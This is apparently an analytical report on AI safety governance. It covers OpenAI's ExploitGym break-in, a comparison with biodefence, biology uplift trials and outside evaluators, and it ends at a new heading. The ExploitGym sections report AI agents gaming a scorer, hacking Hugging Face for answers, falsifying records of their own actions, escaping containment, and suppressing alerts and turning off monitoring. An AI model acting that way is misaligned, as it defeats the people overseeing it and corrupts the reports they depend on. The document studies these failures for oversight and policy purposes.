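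ExploitGym unintentionally included many impossible tasks. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks discussed on the board. The agents had little reason to stop, because the test did not reward them for reporting that a task was impossible.

In July, OpenAI had said that the models broke into Hugging Face to obtain the solutions. METR found that the attack grew mainly out of attempts to learn how the automatic scorer worked. Within hours, agents had worked out how to produce the correct answer to any task, but they expected the scorer to reject answers obtained by cheating. According to OpenAI, its version of the scorer did not check for cheating, so the attack did not improve the agents' scores.

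According to METR, the agents already had the answers, so hiding the answers better would not have stopped them. The agents also looked for ways to falsify the records of their own actions. About 7% of the records that METR evaluated contained small falsifications, which is a problem for a company that relies on those records to supervise its models. Some agents called the attack unethical in their reasoning and left.

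The inquiry was only partly independent. METR took no payment, but it used free access to OpenAI's models worth about $400,000. OpenAI set the dates that the inquiry covered and could remove non-public information from the published text. METR says that it marked any removal that mattered to its conclusions. It also says that it considered the risk of discouraging companies from inviting outsiders when making drafting decisions. The inquiry did not cover the attack on OpenAI's own network or the company's handling of the incident.

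METR could therefore report much more about the agents than about the people in charge of them. A commenter on *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior* on the forum LessWrong wanted outsiders to have the same access and editorial freedom as the US agency that investigates plane crashes. CrowdStrike, the security company that helped OpenAI check its own findings, is also a Daybreak partner. It therefore has a business interest in good relations with OpenAI, though that doesn't show that it was lenient.

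### The warnings before the attack

OpenAI had several chances to stop the agents. In late May an internal team saw an agent using an improvised message board and reaching the internet without permission. On June 27 a security tool raised an alert, and responders traced the activity to an ExploitGym run. They found agents were using the shared service as a message board, but the on-call staff advised that nobody needed to stop the run.

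On July 4 the agents' activity knocked the service out. Responders found that someone or something had gained administrator access. They removed the agents' credentials and blocked the routes they knew about. The tests resumed on July 7, and the next day the agents had a new message board. OpenAI says the leaders who handled the July outage did not understand that agents had been communicating, although the team in May and the responders in June had seen them doing so.

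The company's staff had found the important facts but failed to pass them on, so more technical skill would not have fixed this. The advice on June 27 also suggests a habit of treating odd behavior in a hacking test as part of the test. Agents in such a test are supposed to attack things, so an alert about an attack looks like a sign that the test is working.

### Pauses and new rules

After the break-in, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its newest models intended for release. This stage of training rewards a model for completing tasks. OpenAI described its new monitoring rules in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). Monitors must cover every training run and test in which a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools. A serious alert goes to the safety, security and research teams. If they can't show within 30 minutes that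 it is a false alarm, they are expected to pause the work.

The new rule requires responders to have a reason to let a run continue, whereas on June 27 staff simply saw no need to stop it. Monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing cost of the work it covers. That is small compared with the cost of a break-in, but across a whole company it gives managers a constant reason to look for exceptions.

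The new protections failed on September 20, when a research model escaped a restricted training environment and the automatic shutdown did not work, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026). OpenAI paused training again. *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026) reported that the company had disclosed only hours earlier that its agents had exceeded their instructions on federal websites during the summer. OpenAI said it expected to have to pause again.

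Two days after that report, OpenAI proposed in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* requiring developers to document the safety of a major training run before continuing it. In November it published *Managing frontier AI risk*, which divides a model's life into research, use by the company's staff, and release. A model needs a review before it moves to the next stage. Research models train without live internet access, and a central system can stop a job's output within 35 seconds of an order.

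The earlier ratings mostly applied at release, and the research model was never going to be released. The new stages add a check between research and the company's own use, and the containment rules cover research itself. Much still depends on monitors, however, and in October OpenAI reported that some of its internal agents had suppressed alerts and turned monitoring off (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*).

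### California's lawsuit

Rob Bonta, California's attorney general, sued OpenAI on November 16. He alleges that the company misled the public about safety and knowingly developed advanced models without the safeguards they needed. He wants a court to declare its conduct a public nuisance, order changes and make the company give up profits from the practices he calls risky. He called the attack "entirely foreseeable", as Huo (2026) reported in *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*.

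According to the complaint, OpenAI told Bonta's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, then refused to give investigators details of all the incidents. The complaint describes the company's response to subpoenas as "just a smattering of publicly available information" (quoted in Smalley, 2026, *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*).

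Spokesman Drew Pusateri answered that the suit singled out OpenAI for a problem that every major AI developer had found. He pointed to the technical and independent reports, the stronger safeguards and a new system for identifying agents that act against instructions. Anthropic and Meta have also disclosed incidents. Pusateri's response fairly answers the claim that OpenAI is unusually reckless, but it doesn't explain why staff restarted the tests on July 7.

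OpenAI's own timeline is the best support for Bonta's claim that the attack was foreseeable, since it shows that staff had seen the same behavior six weeks earlier. It also shows why publishing such timelines is useful, but companies may be less willing to publish them if they become evidence in court. A duty to report incidents would remove that choice. The AI Kill Switch Act, a bill introduced in Congress two days after OpenAI's disclosure, includes a reporting duty, but only for events "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing", according to *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*. Read literally, that could excuse a company from reporting a break-in that began as a test, as this one did.

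### Do defenders need these models?

OpenAI justifies Daybreak much as Anthropic justified Glasswing, by saying it gives defenders a head start. In *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, the company calls the present a "defender's window" that may soon close. Leading models had also been refusing legitimate requests from many defenders, according to Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026).

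Hugging Face's staff investigated the break-in with open-source models, which people can run on their own computers. One of the models was Chinese, as Sherman (2026) noted in *What the OpenAI-Hugging Face incident reveals about US-China AI interdependence*. OpenAI admitted Hugging Face to Trusted Access only afterwards. Willison called the episode the strongest case yet that unequal access to models makes it harder to secure software.

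Permissive models can cause accidents for customers as well as for their developer. OpenAI built a new test from the hardest ExploitGym tasks to see whether models would attack surrounding systems instead of solving the problem. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its usual safeguards, tried to attack them in 56% of runs, and Astra never did. OpenAI says this isn't normal use, but security customers also give models difficult hacking tasks with fewer safeguards than normal.

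OpenAI advises Daybreak customers to run the models in a sandbox and to test its limits regularly. OpenAI's own sandbox had failed a month before it gave that advice, and few customers have as many engineers as OpenAI to build one. The company also encourages customers to use a tool that reviews an agent's riskier actions before the agent carries them out. OpenAI found that this tool would have flagged many of the dangerous actions in the July attack, which is a good reason to require it, as the company requires hardware keys.

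### Who built, ran, approved and sold the models

OpenAI separated some of these roles at release. The Safety Advisory Group makes a recommendation, leadership decides and board members can delay a launch, so approval does not rest only with the people who built the model. But the executives who can reject the group's advice are also responsible for the company's sales, and only the board committee is outside management.

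The separation was much weaker during testing. In its August account, OpenAI mentions "an internal team" and incident responders but doesn't say whether they answered to the researchers who had trained the model. It also promised clearer rules on who can stop a run and who can approve restarting it, which suggests that staff had been unsure who had that authority. Under the new rules, safety and security staff receive the most serious alerts at the same time as researchers, so a research team can no longer be the only one to know. This improves the separation of roles, though the safety, security and research teams still work for the same executives.

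The new rules do little to separate OpenAI's measurement of cyber risks from its sale of cyber defenses. In the July post that disclosed the break-in, OpenAI also encouraged other defenders to apply for trusted access. The advice may have been good, but it turned an account of the company's failure into an advertisement for its products, a few months after its chief executive, Sam Altman, had mocked Anthropic for doing much the same. OpenAI announced GPT-6 Cyber on November 5, 13 days before it published the review stages.

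## Biological defence: army laboratories and AI companies

AI companies test whether their models could break into computers or help someone make a biological weapon. Some also invest in biological defence or sell their strongest models to biologists. Governments have faced a similar conflict since they gave up biological weapons but kept studying them for defence. A laboratory that tests vaccines against a deadly microbe has to keep the microbe, so even a country that does not want to attack anyone holds material that could kill many people.

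### A ban that depends on purpose

The United States made weapons from several diseases, including anthrax and Q fever, until President Nixon ended the programme on November 25, 1969, according to NTI's *United States Biological Overview*. Defensive research continued, much of it at Fort Detrick, the army base in Maryland that had been the centre of the weapons programme.

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972, which the United States ratified in 1975, bans microbes and toxins of types and in quantities that have "no justification for prophylactic, protective or other peaceful purposes". It also bans equipment designed to spread them for hostile purposes, but it doesn't mention research. Whether a laboratory breaks the treaty therefore depends on the purpose of its work. A laboratory could hold a gram of anthrax spores to test a vaccine on animals, but holding the same gram as a step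 towards a bomb would breach the treaty. American law similarly treats a break-in to a foreign computer as spying or as a military operation, depending on the intruder's purpose.

Outsiders can't easily check whether a laboratory's work is meant for defence. A tonne of spores would suggest a weapons programme, because no vaccine test needs that much, but a small stock could serve either purpose. The Biological Weapons Convention has no inspectors. Its members send one another annual declarations about their defensive work, and a member that suspects another can complain to the UN Security Council.

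Threat assessment, finding out what an attacker could do, is the hardest work to classify as defensive or offensive. Before a government pays for a vaccine, it wants to know whether an enemy could produce a particular microbe, spread it, or alter it so that existing vaccines fail. Scientists can answer some of these questions on paper, but to answer the rest by experiment they have to do part of what the attacker would do. The two kinds of programme look clearly different only later, when defensive programmes turn to vaccines and detectors and offensive ones to stockpiles and training.

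### Three secret projects

*U.S. Germ Warfare Research Pushes Treaty Limits* (Miller, Engelberg and Broad, 2001), published in The New York Times on September 4, revealed that the United States had been doing such experiments in secret. The research "mimicked the major steps a state or terrorist would take" to build a biological arsenal. In a project called Clear Vision, the CIA built and tested a copy of a small Soviet germ bomb. In Bacchus, a Pentagon team built a small production plant from commercial equipment to see whether terrorists could do the same unnoticed. The plant made only harmless substitutes. In Jefferson, the Defense Intelligence Agency planned to recreate an altered strain of anthrax that Russian scientists had reported, to learn whether the American vaccine worked against it.

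The defensive case is strongest for Jefferson, because it is hard to establish whether a vaccine works against a strain without having the strain. Bacchus could show intelligence agencies which purchases to watch for. The case for Clear Vision is the most doubtful, because the treaty's ban on delivery equipment has no exception for small quantities. The government answered that a bomb built for study is not designed for hostile purposes.

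Officials called all the work defensive and therefore lawful. Pentagon lawyers reviewed Jefferson and agreed, according to MDWiki's *Project Jefferson*, but they worked for the department that ran the project. *Project Clear Vision* notes that the United States had left the bomb tests out of its annual declarations. Declaring them would have been the simplest way to support the claim of a peaceful purpose, but it would also have shown adversaries which weaknesses worried the Americans.

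Other governments said little in public. Brugger, in *International Reaction to Secret U.S. Bio-Weapons Research Muted*, noted that the news came only weeks after the United States had rejected a negotiated protocol to strengthen the treaty's enforcement. Any country that built a germ bomb could now call it a test and cite the American precedent.

The argument resumed in February 2004, when George Korch, deputy director of a new government biodefence centre at Fort Detrick, described its plans to a Pentagon workshop on pest control. His slides listed tasks that included acquiring, growing, modifying and dispersing dangerous microbes. Leitenberg, Leonard and Spertzel argued in *Biodefense crossing the line* that such work could amount to weapons development under the name of threat assessment, and that other countries would certainly see it that way. James Leonard had led the American delegation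 that negotiated the treaty, and Richard Spertzel had worked at the army's own biodefence institute before inspecting Iraq's weapons programme for the United Nations.

The Arms Control Association's *Biological Threat Assessment* added the practical objections that suspicion about American research could lead other countries to start similar work, and that someone could steal the new microbes or the knowledge of how to make them. *United States biodefense, international law, and the problem of intent* (2006) described a wide grey area between permitted and forbidden work, and also warned that threat assessment could encourage "defensive" programmes abroad.

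Supporters replied that a government can't choose sensibly between vaccines without knowing which attacks are feasible, and that guesses could waste years and billions of dollars. This argument is a good reason to do some experiments. It is weaker for experiments that create a new danger, because the defenders then have to protect people against their own invention as well. It also assumes that the results will change what the government buys, since a secret finding that leads to no new vaccine or detector adds to the risk of theft without protecting anyone.

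### The anthrax letters

In September and October 2001, someone posted letters containing anthrax spores to news organizations and two US senators. Five people died and 17 fell ill. The FBI at first concentrated on Steven Hatfill, who had worked at the army's biodefence institute at Fort Detrick. He sued, and in 2008 the government settled for about $5.8 million. By then investigators had turned to Bruce Ivins, who had worked on anthrax vaccines at the same institute for many years. He killed himself in July 2008 as prosecutors prepared to charge him. In February 2010 the Justice Department closed the case, concluding that Ivins had acted alone.

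The investigators relied partly on genetic evidence that the spores in the letters shared rare mutations with spores in a flask that Ivins looked after. They also pointed to his unexplained late nights in the laboratory and to misleading samples that they said he had given them. But more than a hundred people might have had access to spores from the flask, and the FBI had to rule out the others by ordinary detective work.

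In 2011 a committee of the National Research Council, which advises the government on science, found that the scientific evidence alone could not establish where the spores came from. In 2014 Congress's audit office criticized how the FBI had checked its genetic tests. Some of Ivins's colleagues doubted that he could have made the powder unnoticed. A panel of psychiatrists and other experts found the case against him persuasive and said the army should never have cleared him for such work. The FBI concluded that Ivins was guilty, but this has not been established because no court ever tested the evidence.

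Whoever sent the letters, the spores almost certainly came from a stock kept for defence, because they belonged to the Ames strain, which American laboratories used for defensive research. The United States had abandoned its offensive programme more than 30 years earlier. Separating attack from defence could not have prevented the letters, because the defenders had to keep the dangerous material.

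Prosecutors suggested that Ivins carried out the attacks to rescue his vaccine project by making it seem necessary. The project was in trouble before the attacks and regained support after them. Before he became a suspect, he helped the FBI examine the powder. Few people understood anthrax, so the investigators had to consult scientists from the laboratories they would later investigate.

The government responded to the letters by spending far more on biodefence, which gave many more people access to dangerous microbes. If each such person has a 1 in 100,000 chance of misusing them in any year, the chance that at least one of 1,000 people does so within ten years is 1 − 0.99999^10,000, or about 10%. With 15,000 people, it is 78%. Better vetting can lower the individual risk, but in this example it would have to cut that risk fifteenfold to offset the growth in numbers.

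### From purpose to outcome

The newest American rules on risky research depend much less on its purpose. They grew out of concern about gain-of-function research, in which scientists alter a microbe in ways that make it more dangerous, for example to learn which natural changes to watch for. In May 2025 President Trump ordered agencies to stop funding dangerous gain-of-function research and to suspend projects that might involve it. According to Huxiu's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), 40 projects, about half of them related to tuberculosis, were still suspended in September 2026.

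The *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), which the White House approved on July 20, sets the lasting rules. It bars federal funding for research that "seeks, achieves, or has a substantial risk of achieving" any of seven outcomes and could do serious harm to society. The outcomes include making a microbe more harmful or easier to spread, helping it resist vaccines or treatments, and recreating an extinct one. Earlier rules focused on listed microbes or those that might cause a pandemic, but these cover any biological agent.

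A defensive purpose doesn't exempt a project from the ban. Read literally, the ban would cover Project Jefferson, which aimed to recreate a strain that the vaccine might not protect against. But under a footnote, officials must weigh the benefits of developing medical protection against the possible harm, so a project's purpose still affects whether they decide the ban covers it.

Research that only might produce a banned outcome goes to a single review body of officials and experts without conflicts of interest. The body has 90 days to make a recommendation, or 30 for an emergency or a project critical to national security. This separates review from funding more than the old system did, but the funding agencies set up the body and make the final decision, so it is more independent of the scientists than of the government. A researcher who breaks the rules can lose federal funds for up to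 five years.

Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist at Stanford who has long wanted stricter oversight, told reporters that the policy could turn out too loose or too strict, depending on how officials apply it. Gigi Gronvall, an immunologist at Johns Hopkins, thought it was meant to discourage all research on infectious diseases. The American Society for Microbiology objected that the banned categories were broad enough to weaken the response to outbreaks, as CIDRAP's *Feds shut down 'dangerous' gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration* reported. Experts quoted in *Can We Prepare for the Next Pandemic Without Studying Dangerous Pathogens?* (Martonicz, 2026) had the same worry. The tuberculosis projects give critics a concrete example, since the disease spreads slowly and doctors can treat it.

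The policy gave agencies until mid-November to issue detailed guidance. It covers federal money. Institutions that take none are encouraged to follow similar procedures and may lose future grants if they refuse. Purely computational work is outside the ban unless it involves a country, institution or person on a list of concern. Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026) points out that the government chose to have a group of agencies monitor biological uses of AI instead of refusing to fund them. The treaty's purpose test also does not restrain an AI model that people use mostly for homework and office work. Developers therefore make most decisions about how to measure a model's biological danger and what to do about it.

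### How developers test a model's knowledge of biology

The easiest test to run is a set of questions written by experts. In one common format, each question lists four to ten statements, and the model must pick out every true one. Random guessing succeeds one time in 16 with four statements and one time in 1,024 with ten. By early 2025, OpenAI's model o3 had outscored 94% of expert virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties, according to METR (2026).

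Such a score shows how well a model answers the right questions, but not whether an untrained person would know what to ask, notice a wrong answer or have the manual skill to act on a right one. Researchers therefore also run controlled trials. They randomly assign people to use either the internet alone or the internet and a model, give both groups the same tasks, and compare the results. The difference is called uplift. If 10 of 100 people succeed without the model and 20 of 100 succeed with it, the model has doubled the chance of success.

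The ability to make biological weapons is harder to test than the ability to hack. A program can check whether an exploit takes over a test computer, but nobody can safely or lawfully let volunteers try to make a real biological weapon. Testers instead use harmless substitutes, or ask for written plans and have experts grade them. Both methods depend more on judgment, so a tester's hopes can more easily influence the result.

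### What the trials found

Early trials found little evidence that AI models help people plan biological attacks. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review, reports that OpenAI tested 100 people with GPT-4 and found at most a mild improvement, which could have been due to chance. RAND found no significant difference between attack plans that teams wrote with and without a model.

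The largest laboratory trial ran in the summer of 2025. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, recruited 153 people with almost no laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates. Over eight weeks, the volunteers had 39 four-hour sessions to attempt, without instruction, basic tasks that together resemble the steps of making a virus. The tasks used a harmless virus. Half of the volunteers could use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety classifiers switched off.

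Four of the 77 people with models (5.2%) completed the core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without (6.6%). Models seemed to help with growing cells, where 69% succeeded with them and 55% without, though the gap was slightly too small to rule out chance. People with models also got further on almost every step the researchers tracked. Combining all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that a model made success about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. Both groups named YouTube as their most useful resource, ahead of any single model, probably because watching someone handle cells teaches more than reading instructions.

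The main result is weaker evidence than it seems, because very few participants succeeded. The researchers had expected about 19% to succeed without a model and 40% with one. They calculated that, with so few successes, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a model that doubled the odds of success, which would have raised the success rate from the internet group's 6.6% to about 12%.

Models helped much more with work on a computer. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) reports on 57 novices who worked on eight sets of biology problems, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Those with models were 4.16 times as accurate as those without (plausible range 2.63 to 6.87). They also beat experts on three of the four sets that allowed a comparison, though the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes a question and no models. Models alone often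 did better than the novices using them, which suggests that people will get more out of them with practice. About 90% of participants reported little difficulty getting sensitive information despite the models' safeguards.

The two trials suggest that in mid-2025 a model could supply much of the knowledge but little of the manual skill. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasters thought that if a repeat of the laboratory trial showed a fivefold uplift, the risk of a human-caused outbreak would be twice as high. Hong and colleagues' results probably rule out an effect that large for 2025's models, but not for the much stronger models that came later or for users with some training. The 2026 review suggests that such users may gain more than novices because they can ask better questions.

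Anthropic has tested some newer models in written exercises. *Section 2*, an online summary of the company's report on Mythos Preview, describes one in which participants wrote virology protocols. Their average score was 0.27 with no model and 0.68 with Mythos Preview working as an agent. Protocols written with Mythos Preview still contained 4.3 critical failures on average, compared with 6.6 for those written with the older Opus 4.6. The improvement in planning was large, but participants didn't have to carry out the protocols.

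### Comparing a model with its rivals

A developer can also compare its model with a competitor's. *Beam Model Technical Report* (November 2026) describes a small trial of whether Beam helped novices plan a dangerous project more than Kimi K3 did, a model that was already available. Beam helped less, though the difference was not statistically significant, and its developer treated the result as one piece of evidence among several.

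The comparison makes sense for a developer, because releasing a weaker model adds little danger if attackers can already use Kimi K3. But a series of such decisions can raise the danger even if no developer is responsible for much of it. If each new model helps novices 10% more than the last, every release looks minor, yet ten releases multiply the help by 1.1^10, or about 2.6. Comparing each model with the internet alone would show the total increase.

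Small trials also favor a developer that wants to release its model, because a trial with too few people usually finds no significant difference whether or not the model is dangerous. The Beam report acknowledges this limitation. Still, finding no difference in a trial of that size gives little reassurance, although finding one would be cause for alarm.

### OpenAI's biodefence investments

In October 2025 OpenAI backed Valthos, a New York biosecurity software company. The next month OpenAI led a $15 million investment in Red Queen Bio, which plans to map the biological threats that AI makes possible and prepare medical defences in advance, according to TechInformed. Goodwin (2025), the law firm that advised Red Queen Bio, says the company also works with leading AI developers. OpenAI's strategy chief, Jason Kwon, told Reuters that more technology was one of the best ways to reduce the risk.

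*OpenAI backs startup aiming to block AI-enabled bioweapons* (Seetharaman, 2025) reported that Red Queen Bio grew out of Helix Nano, a drug company that had helped OpenAI create its tests of biological risk. Sam Altman and OpenAI board member Nicole Seligman had invested in Helix Nano and received shares in the new company. Kwon had an indirect stake worth less than $2,500.

OpenAI thus builds models that may raise the danger, measures that danger with tests that Helix Nano helped create, and part-owns Red Queen Bio, which sells protection from it. An alarming test result would help Red Queen Bio find customers, but $15 million is far too small a sum to affect OpenAI's decisions. It is 0.003% of the $500 billion at which a deal had valued OpenAI shortly before. OpenAI has a much stronger motive to find too little danger, because it is under pressure to release new models. The personal stakes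 of Altman and Seligman are a more serious concern, because their sizes are not public.

OpenAI dealt with the conflict by keeping the three out of the decision. Its chief compliance officer and board members without a stake approved the investment. This is standard good practice for a purchase, but the conflict continues after the deal. OpenAI's announcements describe no rule on whether Red Queen Bio may see biological test results before the public does, or whether people with a stake in Red Queen Bio may help design the next tests.

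SecureBio, which contributed to Zhang and colleagues' trial, has received $17.2 million from OpenAI's nonprofit foundation to expand a system that looks for new outbreaks in wastewater and nasal swabs. Another division of SecureBio tests OpenAI's models. SecureBio says the two divisions have separate leaders and budgets. In April, while the grant was still undecided, the testing division published serious criticism of GPT-5.5's safeguards. This criticism is better evidence of independence than separate leaders and budgets, but it is one case, and SecureBio may want another grant.

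### Anthropic's access for biologists

Anthropic's conflict comes mainly from selling the model itself. In announcing Mythos 5, Anthropic wrote that its protein specialists had used the model to speed up parts of drug design about tenfold. Drug companies would pay well for that. But Anthropic also wrote that these models' ability in research biology could substantially help people who want to do harm. The filters on Fable therefore block much biomedical research, and researchers in that field have to apply for Mythos.

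The filters affect only a small share of all sessions, but they affect biologists more because biologists make many of the requests that look dangerous. A vaccine researcher and someone planning an attack may ask the same question about the same virus. The filter can't identify the purpose of a question any better than a treaty inspector could, so Anthropic checks the customer instead.

This approach resembles the security checks at Fort Detrick, and the anthrax letters show its limits. If the FBI was right that Ivins sent them, the attacker was a trusted expert with a legitimate reason for everything he had. Anthropic has one advantage over the army because it records what users ask the model, whereas a scientist working alone in a laboratory at night may leave little trace.

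Anthropic also has a financial reason to relax its rules on biology, because restricting biology loses it sales to drug companies. The company was responsible for both the biology trials of Mythos Preview and the decision about its release, and its own report covers both. As with hacking, it has published no rule separating the people who run the tests from those who sell access.

### Keeping testers honest by procedure

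Hong and colleagues' trial separated roles through its procedures rather than its organization chart. The researchers registered their main measure of success before the volunteers began, and their analysis plan before they learned who had used a model. An independent statistician assigned volunteers to groups using random numbers that NIST publishes. The researchers had fixed in advance which numbers to use, so nobody could pick a convenient assignment. John Kelsey, who had worked on the standard that included Dual_EC_DRBG, helped design NIST's public source of random numbers. Two couriers shuffled the volunteers' samples, and the scientists who judged the samples didn't know which group each came from.

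The method had gaps. The researchers lowered the threshold for success in one task after the volunteers had finished, though before they knew which group each volunteer was in. The funders had no authority over the design, but two of them each had a representative on the advisory board that authorized publication. One of the two was the Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI companies, so a result that embarrassed those companies would have needed approval from a board that included their association.

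Even so, a company could copy most of this cheaply. If it set the measure of danger and the level that would trigger restrictions before seeing any results, its executives would find it much harder to explain away an unwelcome result. The trial could still be too small, so the company would also have to state in advance the smallest effect the trial could detect.

### No patch for a disease

When the NSA reported the Windows flaw in 2020, Microsoft could fix the code and send the update to every customer. No one can correct a weakness in the human immune system that way. The fastest vaccine development so far, for Covid-19, took almost 11 months from the publication of the virus's genetic sequence to the first approvals, and vaccination took roughly another year to reach half the world's people.

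Coordinated disclosure therefore doesn't carry over to biology. Publishing a software flaw with its patch gives attackers a method that soon stops working on computers whose owners install the fix, while publishing a way around a vaccine could give them one that works for years. The case for giving defenders a head start is weaker for the same reason. Anthropic's researchers expected its lead in hacking to last six to 12 months. A software company can repair many flaws in that time, but even working as fast as they did on Covid-19, scientists might produce one vaccine, against a disease they had already identified.

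Biology also gives defenders an advantage, because an attacker needs materials, equipment and practical skill as well as advice. Companies that make DNA to order can check what customers request. But new American screening rules apply only to federally funded science. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* urges Congress to extend them to all buyers.

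Screening of DNA orders, cleaner indoor air and early detection of outbreaks work against many diseases, and none of them requires creating a new microbe or eliciting dangerous advice from an AI model. An organization that does no offensive work could run them with little disadvantage, whereas in computing the best defenders often need an attacker's skills. SecureBio's outbreak detection is mostly this kind of work.

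Red Queen Bio's plan is closer to threat assessment, because the company has to work out what someone with a powerful AI model might make. It will look for new risks using laboratory experiments as well as models, though nobody has reported that it makes dangerous microbes. The 2026 funding ban would not apply to a private company that made them with its own money, but the company would still be subject to rules on handling the most dangerous microbes and to a criminal law that, like the treaty, allows such work only for peaceful purposes.

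## Outside evaluators of dangerous AI capabilities

One remedy for the AI companies' conflict of interest is to have someone else measure how dangerous their models are. Government institutes, a few nonprofits and a growing number of commercial firms do some of this work, but they can test an unreleased model only if its developer agrees. To measure hacking ability, they also have to build targets and run models with weakened safeguards. In the summer of 2026, two evaluators had accidents of their own.

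### Who tests, and who pays

Britain created its AI Security Institute (AISI) within the science ministry in November 2023. According to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026), it has £360 million (about $480 million) in public funding, while its American counterpart will receive about $10 million this year. The British sum probably covers several years, but even spread over ten years it would be almost five times the American amount per year.

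*Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) points out that AISI cannot legally make a company hand over a model. It relies on goodwill and on agreements between the British government and developers including Anthropic, OpenAI and Cohere. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) reported that the White House's cyber office had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from AISI until American agencies had tested them. The administration dropped the request after 17 days.

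The American counterpart is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). It is part of NIST, which adopted Dual_EC_DRBG on the NSA's advice. In May 2026 CAISI signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI and said it had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased models (NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*). Developers often give it versions of their models with reduced safeguards or none. Experts from across government can join the tests, some of which may take place on classified systems.

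METR, which investigated the Hugging Face break-in, is a nonprofit funded mainly by donations. It accepts free use of companies' models but no fees, as it did in that investigation.

Commercial firms work for the companies whose models they test. Irregular, a security-testing firm based in Tel Aviv, has OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta as clients. It raised $80 million in September 2025 at a reported valuation of $450 million, according to ComplexDiscovery. Scale, which prepares training data for AI developers, built a test of chemistry risks with CAISI to help government agencies judge models (FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026)). Meta bought 49% of Scale in 2025, so the government is using a test from a company nearly half owned by a developer whose models the government may have to judge.

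### One evaluation, from agreement to publication

The 2024 evaluation of OpenAI's o1 is an early example of outside testing. That April, the British and American institutes agreed to test models together and share access to them. In August, the American institute, CAISI's predecessor, signed an agreement with OpenAI that let it examine major models before and after release. OpenAI then gave both institutes access to o1 shortly before its launch.

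Each institute ran its own tests and compared o1 with older models from OpenAI and Anthropic. The US institute tested hacking with 40 public challenges in which a model must break into a practice system and find a hidden piece of text. o1 solved 45% of them, and the best older model solved 35%. The UK institute used 47 challenges, most of them unpublished. On those it considered suitable for a cybersecurity apprentice, o1 solved 36% and the best older model solved 46%.

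The American institute therefore found o1 ahead of every model it had tried, though by only four challenges, which luck could explain. The other institute found o1 behind the best model it had tried. A company that had hired only one of them could have honestly published either result, depending on which it chose.

OpenAI released o1 on December 5, and the institutes published their findings on December 18. Neither institute had the power to delay the launch, and the report came out too late for the public to use it to argue for a delay. AISI has worked faster since then. It was the only government body outside the United States to get Mythos Preview for safety testing, and it published its results six days after Anthropic announced the model. In July 2026 the two institutes assessed the Chinese model Kimi K3 and found that it trailed the leading American models at hacking. They needed no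 agreement to test it because anyone can download it.

### Who controls the findings

AISI publishes many of its own results, including some that embarrass companies. CAISI's freedom to publish is less secure. In June 2026, Republican senator Budd wrote to ask about reports that the government had told CAISI to stop publishing its findings (Budd 2026). The Kimi K3 assessment came out the next month, so any ban was not total. But the administration would be glad to publish a finding that a Chinese model lags behind, so the assessment doesn't show that CAISI could publish an unwelcome one.

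Budd's letter came just after President Trump signed an executive order on June 2. The order told the Treasury, the NSA and the government's civilian cyber agency to develop a classified way of measuring how well AI models can hack. A model that does well enough becomes a "covered frontier model", and the NSA's director decides when to share the assessment with the model's developer.

Developers can decline to hand over a model before release, but they can't opt out of the label (Breaking Defense, 2026). The magazine quoted Christopher Koopman, the head of a think tank, who objected that the NSA would decide with a benchmark "you can't see or contest". In August, Forlini (2026) reported that the White House had shared the rules of the voluntary testing programme only with companies that might take part. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported that the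 rules were still unpublished on September 10.

The government has good reasons to keep some of this secret, since developers could train their models on published questions, and a list of the attacks that worry the NSA would help attackers. But it could publish the threshold, the number of models tested and the reasons for a label without revealing the questions. Developers currently have to trust the NSA about the benchmark, as NIST did about Dual_EC_DRBG.

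### The NSA as examiner

The NSA's deputy director wants the agency to have access to "all" AI models (DiMolfetta, 2026, *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says*). Companies in the voluntary programme can give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before wider release. The government can also help choose the trusted partners who get the model early (SecureWorld, *Trump AI Executive Order Gives NSA Classified Role Over Frontier Models*).

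The NSA is well qualified to evaluate dangerous AI cyber capabilities because it knows how real intrusions work. It can judge whether a model's attack would succeed against a defended network, whereas a university team has to guess. AISI made a similar argument in 2024, writing that state-backed evaluators can draw on national security expertise that others lack.

The NSA also has an interest in the results, though, because it has reason to want few others to have a model as good at hacking as Mythos. If a danger rating delayed public release, the NSA would have early access while most defenders waited. Nobody has shown that this interest has influenced a rating, but outsiders couldn't tell if it had, because the benchmark is secret.

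AISI has ties to British intelligence, though it doesn't break into foreign networks itself. The UK government says AISI works closely with defence science agencies and with the NCSC, which is part of GCHQ. Its director at the end of 2025, Adam Beaumont, had been GCHQ's chief AI officer. A developer that shares an unreleased model with AISI therefore has some reason to wonder who else will learn about it. But AISI publishes enough for outsiders to check much of its work.

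### Evaluators also build attacks

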